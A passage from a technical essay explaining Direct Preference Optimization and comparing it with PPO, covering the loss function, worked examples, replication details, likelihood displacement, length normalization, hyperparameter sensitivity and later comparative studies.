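Rafailov and colleagues also use $Z(x)$ to explain part of PPO's instability. Some prompts tend to get higher scores than others whatever the policy does, and without a baseline for each prompt the updates are noisy. PPO learns a baseline with its value network, which can be hard to train. DPO always compares two responses to the same prompt, so it needs no baseline. Rafailov and colleagues support this explanation with algebra but did not run an experiment to isolate the effect.

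### The code and one worked pair

The core of a DPO program is four lines, shown here in simplified form:

```
chosen_ratio   = logp(policy, chosen)   - logp(reference, chosen)
rejected_ratio = logp(policy, rejected) - logp(reference, rejected)
margin = beta * (chosen_ratio - rejected_ratio)
loss   = -log(sigmoid(margin))
```

The function `logp` sums the log probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a response, given the prompt. The PyTorch code in the paper's appendix computes the last line with a single function, `logsigmoid`. If it computed the sigmoid first and then took the log, the sigmoid of a very negative margin would round to zero and the loss would become infinite.

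Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth of the reference model's probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The sigmoid converts this to a 62% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response, and the loss is about 0.47.

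At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance is 50%, and the loss is about 0.69. If the log-ratios had moved in the wrong direction, to −3 for the chosen response and +2 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.97.

The example also shows how β limits drift without a separate penalty. The margin has to reach about 2.2 for the model to give the labeler's choice a 90% probability. That takes a gap of about 22 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1, but only 4.4 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the data while staying closer to the reference model.

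### What each pair contributes

The gradient of the loss, which determines each update, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_l - \hat r_w\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In the worked example the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, and for the reversed pair it would be 0.62. At a margin of 5 the weight is below 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

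This weight matters because the loss can always fall further if the rejected response becomes less likely. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a simpler method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times, so the researchers left it out of their main summarization and dialogue tests.

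The paper's appendix gets this weight backwards. Its derivation of the gradient starts with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, and a second mistake undoes only part of the swap. The resulting formula gives the most weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Nathan Lambert's textbook has the correct derivation. Published formulas for RLHF also contain sign errors, but this mistake is harmless to almost everyone because PyTorch computes the gradient from the loss automatically, so an implementer only has to copy the loss correctly.

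Other groups were also trying to avoid reinforcement learning in 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three such methods. One of them, SLiC-HF, requires the chosen response's log probability to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and adds a supervised loss to keep the text fluent. The user has to set both the margin and the weight of the supervised loss. Another, RRHF, still needs a reward model to rank the responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers SLiC-HF the first modern method of this type and says it is hard to know why it didn't catch on. DPO had the advantage of a loss derived from the objective people were already using, with β as the only new setting.

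### The PPO details that DPO removes

Much of the know-how that earlier teams had recovered from OpenAI's code has no place in a DPO program:

| PPO detail | Why DPO does without it |
|---|---|
| Reward model, its output layer and the scaling of its scores | The policy's log-ratio takes the place of the score |
| Fixed score of −1 for badly ended text | The program generates no text that needs a score |
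| Value network, its starting point and early training | There is no future reward to predict |
| Advantage estimation, with its λ and discount factor | The loss applies to whole responses |
| Whitening of rewards and advantages | There are no rewards or advantages to rescale |
| Clipping of probability ratios and value predictions | The program doesn't reuse samples from an earlier policy |
| Controller for the KL penalty | β stays fixed, and the reference model is part of the loss |
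| Sampling temperature and response length during training | The dataset already contains the responses |

By the rule of thumb used for PPO's four models, DPO also needs half as much memory, about 126 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters, because it trains one model and keeps one frozen. Neither the reference model nor the dataset changes during training, so a program can compute the reference probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model. The DPO code from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, does this. Lambert says unloading the model saves half of peak memory, but by the same rule of thumb it would save only about a ninth when all the policy's weights are trained.

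The Stanford team also published working code. The README of its repository, *direct preference optimization*, gives a complete example using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a public dialogue dataset. On four A100 GPUs, supervised fine-tuning took about an hour and a half and DPO took two hours and 45 minutes. The README also links to logs from both runs, so a newcomer can compare curves right away, whereas Huang's team first had to get an old program to run.

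Using a library is even simpler. The opening example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation names a model and a dataset and then starts training, and the user doesn't have to choose any other settings.

### The details that remain

The code in the paper's appendix takes the log probabilities of complete responses as input. Readers have to write the code that computes them, which takes much of the same know-how about handling text as PPO. That code has to tokenize the prompt and response as in the model's earlier training, then sum the log probabilities of the response tokens, including the EOS token but not the prompt or padding.

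Some programs average the log probabilities over the length of the response instead of adding them up. If both responses in the worked example had 50 tokens, averaging would shrink the margin from 0.5 to 0.01, and the loss would be 0.69, almost the same as before training. Averaging is a valid variant and the default in Ai2's code, but it needs a much larger β.

Hugging Face's program handles some of these details through its defaults. It turns dropout off, for the same reason as in PPO. If the user provides no reference model, it uses the policy as it was before training. It cuts sequences to their first 1,024 tokens, so a long response loses its ending, including the EOS token. If the tokenizer has no padding token, the program uses EOS instead. This is safe only if it tracks which positions are padding, because otherwise it could exclude the real EOS along with the padding.

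In some of the paper's examples, the model keeps writing after it should have stopped. Two of the DPO dialogue responses run into the length limit, one while still offering to write an essay. Asked for 7 plus 2, the model answers nine and then invents a theory of "arithmatic prefixes". Rafailov and colleagues don't explain why. Faulty handling of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token would produce this behavior, but so would training data in which people preferred longer answers.

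PPO's probability ratios should start at 1, and DPO has a similar check. Its first loss should be 0.69, because the policy and the reference model start out identical. A different value suggests dropout, the wrong reference model or a difference in how the two models receive the text. The check misses mistakes that affect both models equally. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected columns of the dataset, the loss would still start at 0.69 and fall normally while the model learned to write the responses people disliked.

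Choosing the reference model also takes some judgment. In theory, it should be the model that generated the responses in the dataset. The public dialogue data came from an unknown model, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference. DPO doesn't sample during training, but someone must still generate the responses and collect people's judgments beforehand. Users of a public dataset inherit its creators' choices about how to do both.

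The settings fit into a few sentences of the paper's appendix. By default, β is 0.1, each batch has 64 pairs, and the optimizer is RMSprop, with a learning rate that rises to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. For summarization, β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues don't explain this change, and elsewhere they write that they did not meaningfully tune β. The list doesn't include the number of passes over the data. Hugging Face uses the same β and learning rate, but with the AdamW optimizer and no gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. The paper's list is far shorter than the 25 numbered details for reproducing OpenAI's summarizer. Even so, according to Lambert, it took others until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that worked well.

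### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested how well DPO optimizes the RLHF objective on a task where they could measure the true reward. A version of GPT-2 continued the first few words of movie reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. To create preference data, the team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to rank the two continuations in each of the six pairs.

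They then trained 22 models with several methods, varying how far each could move from the reference model. For PPO they used target KL values from 3 to 12, and for DPO β from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps they measured each model's reward and its KL divergence. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, although DPO learned only from which of two texts had scored higher. A bad reward model can't explain this result, so PPO must have optimized poorly with the settings they used.

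The summarization experiment used OpenAI's human comparisons and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that CarperAI had already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. When each model always chose its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At higher sampling temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's changed much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

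A gap of four points is small for an automated judge, so the team also asked people. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields, compared summaries directly:

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Preferred by people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Preferred by GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
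| Preferred by GPT-4, prompt asking for concision | 54% | 32% | 12% |

People preferred DPO, but not by a wide margin. The 272 judgments cover only about 150 pairs of summaries, since two people usually judged each pair, so the true rate of preference for DPO could plausibly be anywhere from just over 50% to about 65%. The two volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4's choices depended on the prompt, and with the simple prompt it chose PPO slightly more often. The team used the other prompt for its main results because GPT-4's choices with that prompt generally matched people's better.

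For dialogue, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those answers. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and using a reward model to choose the best, which is too slow for everyday use. The researchers did not check GPT-4's judgments of dialogue against people's, and one published example gives reason to doubt them. The DPO model answered that 7 plus 2 is nine and then rambled, and GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer, "11", and called it correct.

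### How strong was PPO in these tests?

The DPO team didn't train its own PPO model for dialogue. It tested a public one linked to CarperAI's trlX library, but couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which this model outperformed the base Pythia model, which had no preference training.

The public model was also larger than the one it failed to beat. The Hugging Face user reciprocate (2023) uploaded it as *ppo_hh_pythia-6B* on January 20, 2023, in two commits. Its weights take up about 13.9 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it has roughly 6.9 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the base model. The repository doesn't describe how the model was trained or which prompt format to use. The training may have failed, or the Stanford team may not have known how to use the model properly. Missing know-how is a likely cause in either case.

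CarperAI and its collaborators later reported much better results in *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023). People preferred their PPO dialogue models to SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time. The researchers described PPO as brittle and said it often takes extensive searches to find good settings. Large batches were critical, and they had to stop training early to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model. In the main text they say that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation significantly improved performance, but in the appendix they call it a small boost.

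The PPO model for summarization was probably weak too. In the human comparison, volunteers preferred it to the SFT model it started from only 57% of the time. Havrilla and colleagues reported more than 70% for a PPO model of about the same size. The two studies used different volunteers and sampling settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Stanford team could have trained a better model with PPO.

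The paper makes it hard to find out why. Rafailov and colleagues give the code and main settings for DPO. For PPO, they mention normalizing rewards, tuning the settings further and using batches of 1,024 in the sentiment test. They also ran an unmodified library version of PPO, but the main text cites trlX for it, while the appendix says it used the settings of TRL, a different library. Anyone repeating the PPO half of the comparison would have to guess at the missing details.

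These weak results are good evidence that PPO was hard to use. The Stanford team were capable researchers who had an open library and tuned PPO themselves for the sentiment test, and DPO still did better with almost no tuning. A group without specialist knowledge of PPO would probably have had similar trouble, so this is the relevant comparison for them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in his letter *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* that the paper made him feel like giving its authors a standing ovation.

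But the same weakness makes the experiments poor evidence that DPO is the better method. They compare DPO with PPO as one team managed to run it in early 2023, and part of DPO's lead may come from details missing from the PPO runs. To find out how much, someone who knew those details would have to train models with both methods on the same data, as later teams did.

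## What DPO's adopters still had to work out

In October 2023, five months after the DPO paper appeared, a team at Hugging Face used DPO to train Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They started from the open model Mistral 7B and collected no human labels. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rates four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

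On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained by RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. This comparison somewhat overstates Zephyr's lead, because GPT-4 tends to favor models that learned from its own output. The comparison with the team's own SFT model is more informative. One pass of DPO raised that model's score from 6.64 to 7.00, while a second round of supervised training, on the chosen responses alone, lowered it to 6.19. DPO's gain therefore came at least partly from the rejected responses.

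A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied the same dataset and settings to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, calling the resulting models Tülu 2. To their surprise, the settings worked at every size. The largest model trained for about a week on 512 Google TPU cores.

These teams did not rely on the DPO paper alone. Both thank Rafael Rafailov and Eric Mitchell, two of the method's inventors, for sharing what they knew about DPO, and Nathan Lambert worked on both models. Like Collins's laser builders, the first adopters had personal contact with people who had already made the method work. Later teams could copy a published recipe instead:

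| | Preference data | β | Learning rate (millionths) | Change to the loss | Compute for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 0.5 | None | 2–4 hours, 16 A100s |
| Tülu 2 70B (2023) | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 0.5 | None | 7 days, 512 TPU cores |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Human comparisons, renewed over six rounds | 0.1 | 10 | Masked formatting tokens, added supervised term | Not published |
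| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | 271,409 pairs, mostly with GPT-4o as judge | 5 | 0.5 | Divided by length | 10 hours, 8 H100s |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | 334,302 pairs, same method | 5 | 0.2 | Divided by length | 19 hours, 64 H100s |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | About 260,000 synthetic pairs | 5 | 1 | Divided by length | 30–40 GPU-hours in outside runs |

Tülu and Olmo are open model families from Ai2, which publishes the data and code along with the weights. Meta published Llama 3's weights and a description of its training, but not its human comparisons.

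By 2026, groups studying other topics ran DPO as a routine step. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI in the training text affects a model's behavior, used Olmo 3's DPO settings with Hugging Face's TRL library. Each run took five hours on six B200 GPUs. Most of the time saved came from cutting the maximum length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, which still left 87% of responses complete. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting what data a model was trained on, describes a run of Olmo 3's DPO stage on eight GPUs. In *GAW-PO* (2026), one pass through 209,000 of Olmo 3's pairs takes about 40 GPU-hours. A small team can now do preference training, but the changes in the table's fifth column and the fiftyfold range in β came from problems that the original DPO paper had not prepared anyone for.

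### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose each response starts with a log probability of −20, and training lowers the chosen one to −25 and the rejected one to −35. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, yet the model is about 150 times less likely to write the response that people preferred. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not be in the dataset.

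Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. To study it in the simplest case, they trained models on a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement in one token. The probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 in every setup. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

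This happens because of how a language model chooses its next token. It computes a vector from the text so far and multiplies it by a stored vector for each token, which gives that token's logit. DPO pushes the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's, and whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out. In this invented example, the first number in each vector represents negation and the second represents how ordinary the word is:

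| Token | Stored vector | Change in logit after one step along "No" minus "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +1 |
| Never | (1.5, −0.5) | −1.5 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1.5), which points away from negation. As a result, "Yes" gains more than "No", the token that the training was meant to reinforce.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

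$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k} h^{l}_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

$h^{w}_{k}$ is the vector the model computes just before token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^{l}_{k}$ is the same for the rejected one. The first term grows when the model's vectors for the two responses are more alike. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the scores were lowest. The amount of shared wording did not predict the drop in probability in this test, although Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested that pairs with few differences in wording caused it.

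The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and used DPO to train each model on its own answers. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and training made refusing in general less likely. This happened even though the pairs were sampled from the model itself, as the DPO paper describes.

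For Llama 3, Meta added 0.2 times the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, which penalizes any fall in that response's probability (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but they got higher refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

The supervised term doesn't always help. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), standard DPO lowered an OLMo 7B model's average on seven benchmarks by 1.6 points, and DPO with a supervised term lowered it by 4.9. Likelihood displacement is often harmless, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, since many good chat models have been trained with DPO without correcting for it. New users therefore have to find out whether displacement matters for their own data.

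### Formatting tokens and longer answers

Meta's other change was to leave the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message out of the DPO loss. Chosen and rejected responses all contain these tokens, so the loss would push their probabilities up and down at the same time. Meta's researchers had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and they suspected that this conflict was the cause. With the tokens left out, the supervised term helped keep the formatting intact.

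Someone working from the original paper would sum over all the tokens of a response, including the one that ends it. Including that end token was apparently a mistake with Meta's data, although Meta published no figures on the effect of leaving it out. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary words, testing a loss that ignores around 50 of the most common tokens.

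DPO models also write longer answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers, DPO lengthened Tülu 2's average answer by 15% at 7 billion parameters and by 40% at 70 billion. The larger model's win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, and some of that gain may be due to length, because judges like GPT-4 tend to prefer longer answers. The same preference affects UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 chose the winning answers in it.

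The loss itself can add to the effect, because it sums over tokens. Suppose training raises the log probability of every token by 0.02. A 100-token answer then has a log-ratio of 2 and a 400-token answer has one of 8. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the same small change per token widens the margin a good deal. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses a version that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response, written $|y|$:

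$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Both answers in the example now count equally. Ai2's code uses this averaging by default, which is why β rose from 0.1 to 5. The two values are equivalent for 50-token responses, but for 500-token responses, a β of 5 in the averaged loss matches 0.01 in the original loss. It is therefore risky to copy a β of 5 from a list of settings that doesn't name the loss.

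The summed and length-normalized versions of the DPO loss are easy to confuse. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized" and cites the original paper, whose loss sums token log-probabilities without dividing by response length. Its own experiments do divide by length, so its results are unaffected. However, a reader who relied on this description and set β to 5 in a program that sums would get a loss perhaps a hundred times too steep.

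### Settings that worked for someone else

Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned β. Ivison and colleagues, who used half the original learning rate, wrote that a rate this low was "required for stable and effective DPO training". Llama 3's rate was 20 times higher than theirs. Both rates can be right, since the models, data and batch sizes differed, but a newcomer can't tell from the numbers which to use.

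The best public record of what happens when someone chooses badly is a set of trial runs in *Tulu 3*. All of them start from the same early SFT model, use UltraFeedback, and report an average over a range of benchmarks:

| Loss | β | Learning rate (millionths) | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | | | | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Divided by length | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 46.8 |
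| Divided by length | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Divided by length | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Divided by length | 15 | 0.5 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Divided by length | 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Divided by length | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only two of the seven DPO runs beat the model they started from, and the worst lost nine points. Among the length-normalized runs, the worst used the smallest β, which allows the most drift from the starting model. The best run differed from one of the poor ones only by making one pass over the data instead of three.

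The team concluded from these runs that dividing by length works best, and later papers repeat this as settled. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Tülu 3 work for the claim that the divided loss outperforms standard DPO. The table is weak evidence for that claim. The team ran standard DPO once, with Zephyr's settings, and the divided version six times. At three passes and the same learning rate, standard DPO did as well as or better than three of the four divided runs. The team didn't try standard DPO with a single pass, the change that helped the divided version most.

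Zephyr's team, by contrast, got its best MT-Bench score after three passes of DPO, even though the model ranked its training pairs perfectly after one, which normally means overfitting. But if the SFT model had itself trained for more than one pass, extra DPO made the model worse.

The SFT model matters because DPO uses it as both the starting point and the reference. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO to Mistral 7B without supervised training first, the model scored 4.76. It never learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

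Settings and data also interact. For its 70-billion-parameter model, the Tülu 3 team tried two data mixes at two learning rates:

| | Rate of 0.5 millionths | Rate of 0.2 millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mix | 72.74 | 71.17 |
| Final mix | 71.14 | 74.35 |

Someone who compared the mixes only at the higher rate would have rejected the better one. Teams still run such searches. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a sweep over both β and the learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) includes DPO in its study of how to transfer a learning rate between models of different depths.

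### A less accurate judge of summaries

In theory, DPO's implicit reward can represent anything that a separate reward model can. Huang and colleagues tested whether it learns as well in practice. As part of their work on OpenAI's summarizer, they trained DPO models and reward models on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate, batch size and data order, and set β to 0.05 to match their PPO runs. Then they checked how often each model's reward agreed with human choices on new pairs. They used four random seeds at each of three model sizes, and DPO was less accurate at every size.

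They suspected three causes. A reward model's loss applies only at the token that ends the text, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains β, which a reward model's does not. Finally, DPO may have a harder task. A reward model can change a score by one point by adjusting its output layer, but a DPO model with β at 0.05 has to change the log probability of the whole response by 20. For a typical 32-token summary, that means nearly doubling the probability of every token.

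The team did not test these explanations separately. They believed that using the same settings for both losses was fair, but it may not have been. The shared learning rate of 0.000003, which they had chosen for the rest of their pipeline, is three times the rate in the DPO paper and six times Zephyr's, so DPO might have done better with a lower one. The result shows that the two losses are not interchangeable under the same settings, and that the proof of their equivalence is little help in predicting what a model learns from a limited number of pairs. It does not show that the DPO models wrote worse summaries, because ranking other people's text is a different skill from writing.

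### How this compares with PPO's know-how

DPO's adopters have much less to learn than PPO's. *Tulu 3* lists seven settings for DPO and 18 for PPO, and its PPO runs also needed a reward model with its own settings. Most of DPO's extra details, such as leaving out formatting tokens or dividing by length, can each be explained in a sentence. But the number of DPO variants has grown quickly. By March 2025, Liu and colleagues needed four categories and many subcategories to sort them, and a newcomer has to decide which to ignore.

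Finding mistakes also takes less machine time with DPO. In the Tülu 3 team's comparison, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run took about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. At those rates, the seven DPO runs in the table above would use about half the machine time of one PPO run. Without much tuning, PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower, and the team thought more work might improve its scores. The team did most of its preference training with DPO because that let it run more experiments. Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO took less compute and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

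Failures are harder to see with DPO. A PPO program generates text throughout training, so anyone who reads it can notice that the summaries have lost their spaces, but a DPO program generates no text. Its loss went down as intended while Llama 3 8B was unlearning its refusals. Perfect accuracy on the training pairs isn't a reliable warning either, since it was harmless for Zephyr. A plot of the chosen responses' log probabilities reveals displacement, but Huang and colleagues saw the chosen rewards fall in their runs too, and such a fall may be benign. The user has to stop training, generate answers and test them for whatever might have broken.

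Those tests have to cover more than the skill being trained. Tülu 2's 70-billion-parameter model improved on AlpacaEval, but its score for answering questions in various languages fell from 53.6 to 35.8. English-only tests would not have shown this drop, which Ivison and colleagues attributed to preference data that was almost entirely in English.

### Making the pairs

Much of the remaining work is on data. Zephyr's team could train in an afternoon because others had already paid for GPT-4's ratings of the responses in UltraFeedback. Meta repeated its data collection six times, using its newest models to write the responses, so that the pairs would resemble what the current policy produced. Its annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred one response, and Meta discarded pairs with only a slight preference. This filter is cruder than Razin and colleagues' similarity score but has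 a similar aim. To use it, a team has to know before collecting data that it should ask annotators how strong their preferences are.

*Tulu 3* gives the fullest account of what such work involves. The team sampled responses from a pool of models, had GPT-4o rate them, and then tested which prompts and responses to include. Some results were intuitive. Prompts that were new to the model helped a little more than ones from its supervised training, and it was useful to include the model's own responses. Others were not:

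- Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs per prompt brought no overall gain.
- Pairs written specifically for math and for coding failed to improve either skill.
- The team used a program to check which responses obeyed the instructions in their prompts, and kept only those that did. This smaller, cleaner set raised the score for following instructions by just one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the final mix contains the unchecked version.
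- The choice of judge hardly mattered. Five different models as judges led to averages between 56.6 and 57.3.

The final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 at 70 billion. The best settings in the team's trial runs improved on the SFT model by 1.6 points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different starting models, but it suggests that better data was worth at least as much as getting DPO to work. Bad settings can lower scores by far more than either improvement raised them, as in the run that lost nine points. But good settings fit in one row of a table, which the next team can copy.

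A dataset can be copied too if its makers release it, but it goes out of date. The Tülu 3 team suspected that UltraFeedback helped its 70-billion-parameter model less because weaker models had written most of the responses. A year later, *Olmo 3* (2025) reported a similar problem. Its developers' first attempt to update the preference data failed, and performance peaked and then fell as DPO training continued. They also limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses in their chat data, which lowered scores after DPO but helped the reinforcement learning that came next.

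## Well-tuned PPO against DPO

In early 2024, ChatGPT and Claude, the best-known products of RLHF, relied on PPO, while DPO models often led academic benchmarks. Shusheng Xu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, suspected that academics were comparing DPO with badly run PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO For LLM Alignment?* (April 2024), they looked for weaknesses in DPO, identified the implementation details PPO needed to perform well, and trained models with both methods on dialogue and programming tasks.

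### A response the reference model never gives

Their theoretical argument uses a prompt with three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The dataset contains a single pair, in which people preferred A to B. Because the two reference probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

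This falls to zero as B's probability approaches zero, however the policy divides the rest between A and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't produce the policy in the second row, because the KL penalty for giving C any probability would be infinite. Xu and colleagues concluded that every policy PPO can find also minimizes DPO's loss, but that DPO can also find policies that PPO can't.

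The last part of that conclusion holds only if C has a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, and the derivation of DPO assumes this. If C's probability is above zero, the argument also works in reverse. Any policy that minimizes DPO's loss has an implicit reward that fits the data as well as a reward model could, and PPO with that reward would lead to the same policy. PPO can then fail in the same way. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.01, β is 0.1, and the reward model, which never saw C in a comparison, scores it one point above A. The formula for the best policy multiplies C's probability by about 22,000 relative to A's, so C ends up with more than 99% of the probability.

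The example also leaves out how training gets from the reference model to the policy in the second row. If a model stored a separate number for each response, DPO would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. C can gain only because responses share the parameters of one network, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. To test this, Xu's team trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each and left many pairs out of the data. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some missing responses too, but PPO's policy avoided them. PPO measures the KL penalty on responses it has just generated, so the penalty rises when the policy starts producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model, whereas DPO's loss covers only the responses in the dataset.

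### Three additions to PPO

For the PPO experiments, Xu and colleagues modified Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. They started with a batch size of 64, then added advantage normalization, then increased the batch size (to 512 by default). Finally, they replaced the frozen reference model with one that slowly follows the policy, as a running average of its weights. A frozen reference model keeps pulling the policy back toward the SFT model, even after the policy has become much better.

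They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored it with a separate reward model that took no part in training. For programming they used the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama and APPS, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty. The APPS figures give the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passed the tests:

| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
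|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On dialogue, plain PPO achieved about 94% of the total improvement. On introductory programming problems, it reduced the SFT model's performance by more than half. Normalizing the advantages only restored the model to its SFT level, and the other two additions improved it further. The team credits large batches with the biggest benefit, but in their figures normalization added 20 points on introductory problems and large batches added four. They tested the additions in only one order, so the table can't show what each would do alone.

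The type of reward probably explains much of the difference between the tasks. A reward model gives every dialogue response a graded score, so each batch contains plenty of information about which responses are slightly better. On APPS, a program earned 10 points if it passed all the tests and nothing otherwise. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 contains no passing program about half the time, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. A batch of 512 almost always contains at least one.

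Large, all-or-nothing rewards also make the advantages large and uneven. Suppose a fifth of the programs pass and the value network predicts the average reward of 2. Each token then has an advantage of 8 in a passing program and −2 in a failing one. Normalizing turns these into 2 and −0.5, and keeps their spread the same from batch to batch even if the share of passing programs changes.

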